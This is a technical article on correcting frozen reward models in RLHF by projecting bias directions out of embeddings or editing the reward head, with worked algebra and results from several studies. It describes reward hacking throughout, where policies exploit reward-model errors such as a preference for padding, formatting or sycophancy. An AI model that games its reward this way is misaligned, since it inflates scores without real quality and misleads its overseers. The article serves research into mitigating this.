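# Correcting a frozen reward model along directions in its embedding space

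## What is a reward model's embedding, and why correct it without retraining?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers fit a second network, the reward model, to a fixed set of them and use it to score each new answer the language model writes during training. The language model, called the policy in the literature, then shifts towards answers with high scores, though some of those scores are wrong.

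Some methods for correcting a reward model leave its network unchanged and modify only the last step, which turns the embedding, a long vector of numbers, into a single score. Whether this is a sensible place to make a correction depends on how the network, the embedding and the score are related.

### From preference pairs to a score

RLHF usually starts from a pretrained language model that developers have fine-tuned on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). For each of many prompts, this SFT model generates two responses and an annotator picks the better one.

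The reward model is typically a copy of a language model, often the SFT model itself, with a new final layer. In the notation of Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, the network turns a prompt x and a response y into a final hidden vector, the embedding e(x, y). The last layer takes the inner product of that vector with a weight vector, called here the reward head, w:

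r(x, y) = w · e(x, y)

The head has one entry for each entry of the embedding. All the other parameters, often billions of them, go into computing e.

To fit the network, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

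Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the preference pairs. This loss depends only on score differences, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Since the head is linear, each difference equals w · (e(chosen) − e(rejected)).

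In the last stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ SFT model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the SFT model's, and β sets how strongly that distance is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy's responses similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

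### The advantage, and what one wrong score does to it

The algorithms subtract a baseline from each reward, and the difference is called the advantage. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the baseline comes from another network, the value function, which predicts the policy's expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. The original version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of an advantage but not its sign. Each response contributes to the update in proportion to its advantage, so a positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

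Suppose the policy generates four responses, A to D. The reward model scores A, B and C correctly but scores D, a poor answer, two points too high.

| Response | Correct reward | Correct advantage | Reward as scored | Advantage as scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +1.25 | 2.0 | +0.75 |
| B | 1.0 | +0.25 | 1.0 | −0.25 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| D | −0.5 | −1.25 | 1.5 | +0.25 |

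The error raises the group mean from 0.75 to 1.25. Training now reinforces D, the worst response, and suppresses B, even though B's score was correct. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes SignCert-PO, a method that starts from sign changes like these in the advantages. If the reward model had overrated all four responses by two points, no advantage would have changed. The advantage of a response is w · (e − ē), where ē is the group's mean embedding, so a fault in the embedding does harm only to the extent that it differs between responses.

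### Reward hacking and the gold-reward test

Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its reward-model score through the reward model's errors, without a gain in quality. Random mistakes in the preference data contribute, but *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) traces reward hacking to a distribution shift that more data of the same kind would not fix. The preference pairs come from the SFT model. Let θ° be the reward-model parameters with the lowest expected loss on such pairs, and θ* the parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the current policy. On the current policy's responses, θ° can do no better than θ*, and the two are normally equal only at the first update. More comparisons of SFT responses bring the fitted parameters closer to θ°, which is the wrong target once the policy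 has changed. The argument assumes that no setting of the parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, which is a mild assumption for a small network.

To see reward hacking happen, one needs a better judge than the reward model, and people are too expensive to consult at every checkpoint. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put a larger reward model in their place. Their "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled pairs of responses and always preferred the one it scored higher. Proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters trained on those labels. The researchers then optimised against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling (draw n responses, keep the one with the highest proxy reward), and tracked the gold score on the side. The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went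 on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two curves fitted the gold reward R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In these formulas, α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient above. Setting each derivative to zero gives peaks at d = α/(2β) and d = exp(α/β − 1).

Two further results are relevant to repairing the reward itself. In these runs the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold reward available at a given distance from the initial policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their hyperparameters. They also calculated that if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, with normally distributed rewards and well-behaved noise, optimisation would partly select for lucky noise, but the expected gold reward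 would still rise with the proxy reward. In the runs the gold reward fell, so the proxies' errors must have had more structure than independent noise, or heavier tails.

Most experiments on correcting reward models use this design, but it can miss errors that the gold and proxy models share, since the gold judge is also a reward model. If both overrate long answers, a policy that pads its answers gets high scores from both.

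Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, recently repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain in gold reward grew roughly linearly with √(log M), with R² between 0.97 and 0.99 for noise-free labels and around 0.95 for noisy ones. This growth is slow, since the 500-fold increase in M raises √(log M) by only 40%. The evidence for its exact form is weaker, because log M fits about equally well for the smallest proxy. They selected among responses from a fixed model, by best-of-n or by reweighting, and trained no policy. Their theory assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on the rewards, which leaves open what annotators could achieve by comparing a policy's latest outputs.

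### Why leave the network alone?

Saving time and money is by itself a weaker reason to avoid retraining than it seems. Ackermann and colleagues timed a run with 1-billion-parameter models on eight A100 GPUs. The two retrainings of the reward model took 52 minutes each, out of 653 minutes in total, and training the policy took most of the rest. Fresh human labelling is expensive, and they rule out retraining after every policy update as computationally infeasible, whereas a new head is only one vector.

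Many teams use a reward model that somebody else trained, and Ono and colleagues point out that the training data for such models is often unavailable. Without that data, a team may be unable to retrain the model even if cost is not an obstacle. A team that has the weights can still compute embeddings and change how they are converted into a score.

The third reason is that the errors may lie in the head rather than the embedding. Zhang and colleagues, whose method AdvPO looks for pessimistic reward heads during training, argue that the embedding inherits general-purpose representations from pretraining on huge amounts of text, whereas the head depends only on the preference data. If so, the embedding e often already contains the information needed for a better score, but the head w weights it wrongly.

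Much of the support for this comes from image classifiers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern. A network trained on them reached 73.8% accuracy on its worst group because it relied on the background. On the same birds against plain grey, it reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. When the training set had no mismatched images, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% with the original backgrounds and 94% with grey ones. So the networks had learned to tell the birds apart, but the last layer gave the background too much weight.

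Deep feature reweighting keeps the network and refits the last layer by logistic regression on a small set of images in which the misleading correlation does not hold. Its reported results match or beat those of the best methods of the time on standard benchmarks. It did not always work in a harder test, where an easy digit was stacked on top of a second picture that carried the real label. When digit and label agreed perfectly in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. Logistic regression on the embedding could still recover the real label if the second picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a photograph of a car or truck.

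Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data. They found that refitting the last layer could improve accuracy on the worst group, but the classifier remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

The classifier results make it plausible that changing only a reward model's head could repair a good deal, but they do not establish this for a reward model under optimisation. Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments in which a language model fine-tuned on a weaker supervisor's noisy labels does well once its last layer is fitted to correct labels, but these are classification tasks too. Under optimisation, a policy's responses drift towards the reward model's mistakes, possibly into text that the embedding represents badly, whereas the test images in the classifier studies stay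 fixed. Deep feature reweighting also needs balanced data, so somebody must already know which correlation to break.

### The case for retraining

If the trouble is that θ° is the wrong target, the direct answer is to aim at θ*. Ackermann and colleagues do this without new labels, in a method they call off-policy corrected reward modelling. They keep the original preference pairs and multiply each pair's loss by an importance weight, the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the SFT model:

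weight = [π_now(y₁|x) · π_now(y₂|x)] / [π_SFT(y₁|x) · π_SFT(y₂|x)]

The annotator's choice cancels out of the ratio because it does not depend on which model wrote the pair. Pairs that resemble the policy's current output get larger weights. After every 100,000 training samples, the method refits the reward model with new weights on the pairs, resets the value function, and measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the SFT model.

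On Reddit summarisation with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models, an 8-billion-parameter gold model rated summaries from ordinary PPO above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Three rounds of the corrected method raised this win rate to 73.6% (averages over three seeds). When GPT-4.1 nano both provided the labels and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about three points, from a single seed.

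It is less clear that the reweighting causes the improvement. Raw importance weights vary enormously for whole responses, so the researchers blend some of the current policy into the denominator and raise each weight to the power 0.001. A pair that has become e^50 times less likely then keeps 95% of its weight, and no pair can gain more than about 0.2%, so the reward model retrains on almost the original data. In a single-seed ablation, PPO scored 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the old reward model gave 67.5%, compared with 68.6% for two rounds of the full method and 71.7% for three. Weakening the penalty instead did not match these scores. None of the ablations refits the reward model with equal weights, which would isolate the effect of correcting for distribution shift. The method also requires the original pairs and the SFT model's probabilities for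 them, so someone who has only downloaded a reward model cannot use it.

The case for retraining is stronger when the labels are fresh. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, they used a gold model to label the latest policy's responses and trained a new reward model with the results. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence. Gains diminished after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The models were small (a policy of 410 million parameters, most reward models of 70 million), and the labels were simulated. Training on the preference pairs from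 every round worked better than training on the newest pairs alone, so a developer without the original preference data would lose part of the benefit.

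## What does a correction along one direction do to the reward?

A developer can correct a frozen reward model's scores in three basic ways: by adding the same vector to every embedding, by removing part of each embedding's component along a chosen direction, or by replacing the reward head. With a linear head, a line or two of algebra shows how each operation changes every reward.

Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates, though real ones have thousands. The first measures how good an answer's content is, and the second measures a stylistic flaw, such as padding. The head is w = (1, 0.5), so each unit of padding adds half a point to the reward. Response A = (1, 0) is sound and plain, and response B = (0.4, 1.4) is weak and padded. A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, so training on this pair reinforces B.

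Some other remedies use directions in the policy instead. Wu and Tang (2026) lower the advantage of samples whose policy activations point along a "shortcut" direction (*From Rebound to Remedy*). Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) project the policy's gradients onto directions taken from clean training (*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*).

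### Adding the same vector to every embedding

If every embedding e becomes e + d, the reward becomes

w · (e + d) = w · e + w · d

The extra term w · d is the same for every response, so it cancels in the advantage, like any constant error, and has no effect on what the policy learns. Subtracting (0, 1) from both embeddings in the example lowers the scores to 0.5 and 0.6, and B's score is still higher by 0.1. In GRPO, the term cancels even if d depends on the prompt. In PPO, it cancels once the value function has learned to predict the shifted rewards.

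Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its hidden states. Adding a fixed vector has a different effect on a reward model because the last layer has a different shape. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, starts from this difference. A language model multiplies its final hidden vector by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, so a fixed vector changes the scores of different tokens by different amounts, which alters their probabilities. A reward model's head has a single row, so a fixed vector changes the score of every response by the same amount.

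### Projecting out a direction

Let p be a vector of length 1. The number p · e is the embedding's component along p, and projection with strength α subtracts that fraction of it:

e′ = e − α(p · e)p

Taking the inner product with w gives the new reward:

r′ = r − α(p · e)(w · p)

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) applies this formula to the final hidden vector, with directions computed from the difference between two groups' mean embeddings. Unlike a constant shift, the correction depends on the response's component along p, p · e, so it can change a ranking. For p = (0, 1), the head's component w · p is 0.5. A has no component along p and keeps its score of 1.0. B has a component of 1.4, so full projection (α = 1) subtracts 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 from its score. B drops from 1.1 to 0.4, and training on the pair now reinforces A.

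If w · p = 0, projecting out p at any strength leaves every reward unchanged, even if p tracks the flaw well. For example, the embedding can represent padding clearly while the head gives it no weight, so a direction that detects a flaw is not always worth removing.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder to turn differences between embeddings into coordinates, some of which track named attributes such as length or confidence. A decoder turns the coordinates back into embedding differences, so each attribute has a decoder vector. Editing the head along these vectors raised accuracy on three benchmarks of reward-model bias by only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, averaged over five reward models. Editing it along directions computed from the covariance between embeddings and coordinates raised accuracy by 6.0 to 15.7 points. The small gain from the decoder vectors could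 mean that they were nearly orthogonal to the head, or that they represented the attributes badly.

The advantage after projection shows another way for the correction to have no effect. With ē again for the group's mean embedding, response i's advantage changes by

−α(w · p)(p · (eᵢ − ē))

If the policy already pads every answer to the same degree, this change is zero, and removing padding from the reward doesn't train the policy to stop. A correction can only reduce a habit if some of the sampled responses lack it.

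### Changing the head

Replacing w by w − v gives

r′ = (w − v) · e = r − v · e

If v = α(w · p)p, then v · e = α(w · p)(p · e), which is the amount that projection subtracts. So a response gets the same reward whether a developer projects its embedding or removes the same fraction of p from the head. At full strength in the example, the new head is (1, 0), which scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.4, as before. Editing the head is simpler because a developer does it once and saves the model, while projection adds a step to every scoring call.

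The same argument applies to any linear edit of the final embedding. Multiplying every embedding by a matrix M has the same effect as using the head Mᵀw, so a new head can produce any reward that such an edit can.

Changing the head w allows slightly more corrections than projecting along a single direction. If v is orthogonal to w, projecting along v leaves the reward unchanged, but subtracting v from the head penalizes responses with a positive component along v. For any other v, subtracting it from the head is equivalent to projecting along v/|v| with strength |v|²/(w · v), though that strength may be negative or far above 1. Methods that search for a whole new head, as AdvPO does while the policy trains, can therefore make the reward depend on a direction that the original reward model ignored.

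The equivalence holds only if every step between the edit and the head is linear. Many language models rescale the last hidden vector to a standard size before the final layer. A projection made before this rescaling changes the scale by a different factor for each response, so no single new head reproduces the effect. *reward-lens* also supports two other kinds of head, multi-objective heads and heads with a gating network. If fixed weights combine several objectives into one score, the weighted sum of the objectives' vectors is a single w, and the algebra still holds. If a gating network sets the weights based on the prompt, each prompt in effect has its own w, so the same projection removes a different amount of reward for different prompts.

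### What the correction costs

A third response, C = (0.8, 1.0), is long because the question called for worked steps, so its second coordinate reflects real quality. The original head scores it at 1.3, the highest of the three. Full projection lowers its score to 0.8, below A's. The embedding records C's useful length and B's padding in the same coordinate, so projection removes both.

| Correction | Resulting head | A | B | C | Ranking |
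|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | C, B, A |
| Subtract (0, 1) from every embedding | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | C, B, A |
| Projection, α = 0.4 | (1, 0.3) | 1.0 | 0.82 | 1.1 | C, A, B |
| Projection, α = 1 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | A, C, B |
| Projection, α = 2 | (1, −0.5) | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | A, C, B |

A partial projection does better here. A strength between about 0.14 and 0.6 leaves a weight between 0.2 and about 0.43 on the second coordinate, which ranks C first and B last. But if C were (0.5, 1.0), no strength would give the right order, because C would need a weight above 0.5 to beat A, and at that weight B also beats A. The developer would then need another coordinate that separates useful length from padding.

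Fein and colleagues had this problem with sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. Their projection could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without side effects, such as reducing agreement with correct ones.

### Removing a direction and penalising it

Full projection gives p zero weight, so the policy gains nothing by padding or trimming its answers. With α above 1, the head's weight on p becomes (1 − α)(w · p), which has the opposite sign to the original. This penalizes whatever p represents, so training pushes the policy to remove it even when it is useful. In the table, C's advantage is still slightly positive after full projection, but α = 2 puts C below the average of the three responses, so training would suppress it.

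The best correction strength varies between models. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the stated confidence a reward model favours and whether its preferred answer is correct. For one 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based model, the correlation rose from 0.18 without correction to 0.33 at half strength and 0.39 at full strength, then fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For a Llama-based model of the same size, it started at 0.35 and stayed there at half strength, but dropped to 0.13 at full strength. In the Llama-based model, full correction apparently removed useful information about confidence along with the bias.

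Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, who edit the head along several directions at once, chose strengths between 1.10 and 2.50 for their eight reward models, so every edited head ended up with a reversed component. This looks like a penalty, but it may partly make up for a badly estimated direction. Suppose the true flaw lies along a unit vector q, the estimate p has cosine c with it, and the head's component along p comes entirely from q. After projection, the weight on the flaw is

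w′ · q = (w · q)(1 − αc²)

With c = 0.8, full projection leaves 36% of the weight on the flaw, and removing all of it takes a strength of α = 1/0.64, or about 1.56. The stronger edit also gives whatever else p contains a negative weight, three quarters the size of the original weight on the flaw. Any strength above 1 penalises p, but only a strength above 1/c² penalises the flaw itself. In practice, c is unknown.

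### Zero weight and zero correlation

Padded answers can still score higher on average after the head's weight on padding has dropped to zero. This happens if padding tends to come with something else that the head rewards, such as a confident tone. BiasReducer aims at the correlation itself. Let z be a response's reading on the coordinate for some attribute, and let c now stand for the vector of covariances between z and each entry of the embedding. Because the head is linear, the covariance between reward and attribute is w · c. The edited head is

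w′ = w − λ(w · c / c · c)c

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is a projection along c/|c| with strength λ, and it leaves a covariance of

w′ · c = (1 − λ)(w · c)

At λ = 1, the reward no longer correlates with the attribute reading on the responses used to compute c. The idea comes from linear concept erasure, a technique for changing embeddings so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen attribute. The guarantee holds only for the responses used to compute c. As the policy changes, its responses may combine attributes differently, and the correlation can return. The covariance vector c also captures anything that correlates with the attribute. If good answers tend to be longer in the source data, correcting for length also removes some of the quality signal.

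Liu and colleagues set λ separately for each attribute. They choose the value that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a fixed budget. Applying one edit per dataset, they compared this with fixed strengths:

| Mean gain in accuracy (points) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Set per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 1.3 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 2.7 | 12.6 | 15.7 |
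| JudgeBiasBench | 1.6 | 4.1 | 6.0 |

Removing half of the component along the direction helped little, and removing all of it did better than the tuned strengths on one benchmark. In every RM-Bench-Hard and Arena-StyleConflict pair, the worse answer has the more appealing style, so neither benchmark can measure the harm from removing a useful style cue.

Training policies against the edited reward tests the correction more directly. The researchers combined several edits on a 7-billion-parameter reward model based on Mistral, then used GRPO to train two small policies, each against both the original and the edited reward. The Qwen policy's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training on the original reward, and 285 after training on the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, rated the edited run slightly higher for quality (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10). The Llama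 policy's answers went from 301 words to 318 under the original reward and 291 under the edited one, with equal quality ratings. Under the edited reward, both policies' answers stayed near their starting length, as one would expect if the edits had removed most of the reward for length without adding a large penalty.

### Several directions at once

To remove k directions, a developer subtracts the component along each:

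r′ = r − α[(p₁ · e)(w · p₁) + … + (pₖ · e)(w · pₖ)]

The formula works as intended only if the directions are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. If they overlap, it subtracts the shared part more than once. For example, we can add a third coordinate for excessive formatting, so that w = (1, 0.5, 0.5), and use estimated directions of (0, 1, 0) for padding and (0, 0.8, 0.6) for formatting. The second estimate overlaps heavily with the first. Subtracting the head's full component along each gives (1, −0.56, 0.08), which penalises padding heavily and still rewards formatting slightly.

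The Gram-Schmidt procedure prevents this. It keeps the first direction, subtracts the second direction's component along the first, and rescales what remains to length 1. Here (0, 0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (0, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 0.6), which rescales to (0, 0, 1). Removing both directions now gives the intended head, (1, 0, 0). With more directions, the procedure subtracts each new one's components along all the earlier ones. The order matters only when the directions have different strengths, because the overlap between two directions gets the strength of whichever comes first.

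For a fixed head, correcting along many directions is the same as subtracting one vector from w, the part of w that lies in the space those directions span. In the example that vector is (0, 0.5, 0.5), and projecting fully along it alone also gives (1, 0, 0). The extra directions help a developer find the right vector to subtract, but they don't make the corrected reward more flexible.

### Editing an earlier layer

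If the developer edits a hidden state h at an earlier layer, a constant shift no longer cancels in the advantage. The remaining layers compute the reward as a nonlinear function f(h), and subtracting a small vector d from h changes the reward by approximately −∇f(h) · d, where the gradient ∇f(h) differs from one response to another. Larger shifts can also produce hidden states unlike those the later layers received in training.

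Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tried such a shift on six 8-billion-parameter reward models that overrate Markdown formatting. They averaged the difference in hidden states between formatted and plain versions of the same answers, then subtracted this vector at each of several layers before the final embedding. This cut average accuracy on RM-Bench from 66.5–70.5% to 47.6–59.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Subtracting the vector at the final embedding would not have changed any ranking.

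The results for Skywork, one of the six models, suggest that the shift went wrong by penalizing formatting. Accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on easy pairs, where the correct answer tends to have the better formatting, and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on hard pairs, where the incorrect answer does. On pairs with matching formats, it fell from 74.9% to 54.0%. A reward model that preferred plain text would produce a similar pattern. One other model behaved the same way, while the remaining four mostly dropped towards chance on all three kinds of pair.

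Sun and colleagues blame entanglement, meaning that the average difference also contains signals about content. Repeated subtraction may also have contributed. Each layer passes most of its hidden state to the next, so the difference measured at one layer already includes much of the difference from the layer before.

Their own method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They pick ten features that respond reliably to Markdown in the first ten layers, set them to zero, and rebuild the hidden states from the rest. Accuracy on hard pairs rose by 7.3 points on average. It fell by 5.1 points on easy pairs, where formatting had been a helpful cue, and by 1.0 point on pairs with matching formats.

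Sun and colleagues compared this kind of decomposition only with a constant shift, not with a projection, so their results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that debiasing requires it. When Fein and colleagues projected out directions at the final embedding, average accuracy on another general benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by less than one point. An early edit can change the reward in ways that no new head can, because later layers respond to the edit differently in different contexts. But zeroing a feature at one layer does not guarantee that the reward ignores formatting, since later layers may recover the same information from other features.

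## How is a direction found from examples of a known flaw?

A developer can find a correction direction by collecting pairs of responses in which only one response has the flaw. The frozen reward model turns both responses into embeddings, and the difference between them, averaged across pairs, shows which way the flaw moves an embedding. Fein and colleagues do this for length, hedging and several other biases. Liu and colleagues do it in HARVE for wrong answers that look right, mostly on legal questions. Sun and colleagues use similar pairs in SteerRM to pick out individual features in earlier layers.

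### Choosing the pairs

The two responses in a pair can be equally good, or the flawed one can be worse. This affects how strong the correction has to be. Let d be the flawed response's embedding minus the clean one's. Projecting along d at strength α changes the flawed response's lead from w · d to

w′ · d = (1 − α)(w · d)

Full projection (α = 1) therefore makes the two scores equal. If d is an average over many pairs, the average lead becomes zero. This is the right result when the responses in each pair are equally good. When the flawed response is worse, it should score lower, which requires α > 1.

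Fein and colleagues mostly kept the content the same in both responses of a pair. For hedging, one response opens with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and the other states the same answer directly. For length, they had a small Llama model solve grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and then rewrite a correct solution with more explanation. The originals averaged 171 words and the rewrites 477. For position bias, they moved the correct option between positions A to D in multiple-choice questions. To estimate directions, they set aside 500 examples from each of three benchmarks and 1,172 from a fourth, BigBench, which mixes 18 tasks.

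Sun and colleagues match the content within each pair even more closely. They had GPT-4.1 mini write answers in Markdown and then remove the markup from a copy of each one, without changing the wording. After removing near-duplicates and faulty copies, they kept 500 pairs, split equally among code, maths, reasoning and chat.

HARVE uses pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. They come from RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs that Liu and colleagues built. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and the better answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each better answer to contain one particular fault, such as an invented court case, a reversed burden of proof or a missing caveat, and three law students reviewed the results. The rewritten answers are about as long as the originals, so a preference for length can't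 explain many of the reward models' mistakes. The other 419 pairs come from an older benchmark, LLMBar, and contain answers that are off topic, or fluent but wrong. HARVE estimates directions from 157 of the 784 professional pairs and uses another 79 to choose the correction strength. The remaining 967 pairs in the benchmark are for testing.

### From pairs to a correction

Fein and colleagues take the embedding at the last token of each response. The direction is the average embedding of the flawed responses minus the average for the clean ones, scaled to length 1. They then remove each embedding's entire component along that direction. If there are several directions, they first make them orthogonal with the Gram-Schmidt procedure.

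HARVE edits the reward head instead, which gives the same rewards as projecting the embeddings. It works in five steps:

1. Score the training pairs and pick the three or four professional categories on which the reward model does worst.
2. In each category, keep the "fooled" pairs, where the hacked answer gets the higher score.
3. Average the embedding differences (hacked minus gold) over those pairs and scale the result to length 1.
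4. Find orthonormal directions that span the same space as the category directions, by singular value decomposition.
5. Subtract α times the head's component in that space from the head.

Without step 2, the edit would often do little. Averaged over all training pairs, the difference between hacked and gold embeddings was almost orthogonal to the head, with a mean cosine of −0.05. On the fooled pairs alone, the mean cosine was 0.24. The selection guarantees a positive cosine because every fooled pair has w · d > 0, but Liu and colleagues take the higher value to mean that fooled pairs isolate the hacking direction better.

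The earlier two-coordinate example shows the effect of such an edit. The head (1, 0.5) scored the weak, padded response B = (0.4, 1.4) above the sound response A = (1, 0) by 0.1. Their difference is d = (−0.6, 1.4). Projecting d fully out of the head changes it to about (1.03, 0.44), and A and B tie. At α = 1.25, A leads by 0.025. C, the long but useful response, still scores highest, whereas removing the padding coordinate entirely put it below A. The edit is small because it only has to reverse B's narrow lead.

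The same algebra helps explain why the best strength for HARVE was above 1 in all eight reward models. In the average fooled pair, setting α = 1.25 turns the hacked answer's lead into a lead for the gold answer that is a quarter as large.

With a single category, the edit is one step of the perceptron algorithm, which moves a linear classifier's weights away from the average difference on the examples it gets wrong. Liu and colleagues call HARVE training-free because it needs no gradient updates, but it still learns from labelled pairs. Each direction comes from only 3 to 20 fooled pairs, nine on average, in embeddings of 1,024 to 6,144 numbers, so part of each direction must be specific to those few examples.

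SteerRM relies on sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. An encoder turns each hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers, into a list f of 131,072 feature activations, nearly all of them zero. A decoder rebuilds the hidden state from the list. In its standard form, training minimises

|h − decoder(f)|² + λ|f|₁

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt state. The second is the sum of the absolute activations, and it pushes most features to zero. Because so few features are active at once, individual features often respond to something recognizable. Sun and colleagues found one that responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown.

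To choose features, SteerRM averages each feature's activation over the tokens of a response and compares the averages for the Markdown and plain versions. A feature scores highly if it is much more active on the Markdown version and the difference varies little from pair to pair. SteerRM sets the ten highest-scoring features to zero. It searches only the first ten layers because the autoencoders, which were trained on the original language model, no longer reconstructed the reward model's hidden states accurately in later layers.

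### Length, hedging and position

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from the Skywork series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and an older one that uses the DeBERTa language model. To test for length bias, they measured how often each model scored a correct maths solution above an incorrect one when the correct solution was short and when it was long. Without a length bias, the two percentages would be equal.

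| Reward model | Short solution, before → after | Long solution, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| Ai2-Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa favoured long solutions and could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones without that cue. The four newer models favoured short solutions, perhaps because their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. Projection narrowed the gap in both cases because it removes the head's component along the direction, regardless of sign. The improvement for Skywork-Llama was not statistically significant.

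On the broader RewardBench 2, the same correction cut the correlation between rewards and response length from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for the Ai2 model. Fein and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that the correction removed an excessive penalty on length. That fits the maths results, but the Ai2 model's rewards on this benchmark already rose with length before the correction, so the correlation doesn't clearly show a penalty.

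The correction for hedging was more consistent. Adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. After projection, the loss was at most 1.8 points, and two models did slightly better with the hedge. The corrected models also had a weaker preference for plain answers that were correct. Before projection, Skywork-Llama preferred the plain version of a correct answer to the hedged one about 99% of the time on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, whether or not it could pick out the correct answer. After projection, it preferred the plain version 65% of the time on questions it got right and 34% on those it got wrong. This is closer to the desired behaviour, though a policy would get less reward for stating a correct answer plainly.

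Fein and colleagues class position bias as tractable, but it often persisted. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four answer positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. But for Skywork-Llama it didn't fall on any of the four multiple-choice benchmarks, and for the Ai2 model it fell on three and rose on one.

Ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2 was largely preserved on average, although single corrections lowered it by about two points for DeBERTa and the Ai2 model. Accuracy does not measure the size of the rewards. In one Skywork model, removing the hedging direction cut the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2, while accuracy changed by 0.1 points. The direction evidently accounted for much more of the reward than a preference about hedges. If a developer then trained a policy with the same KL coefficient β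 without rescaling the rewards, the KL penalty would be weighted roughly four times as heavily relative to reward differences like these.

### Agreement with the user and model-specific style

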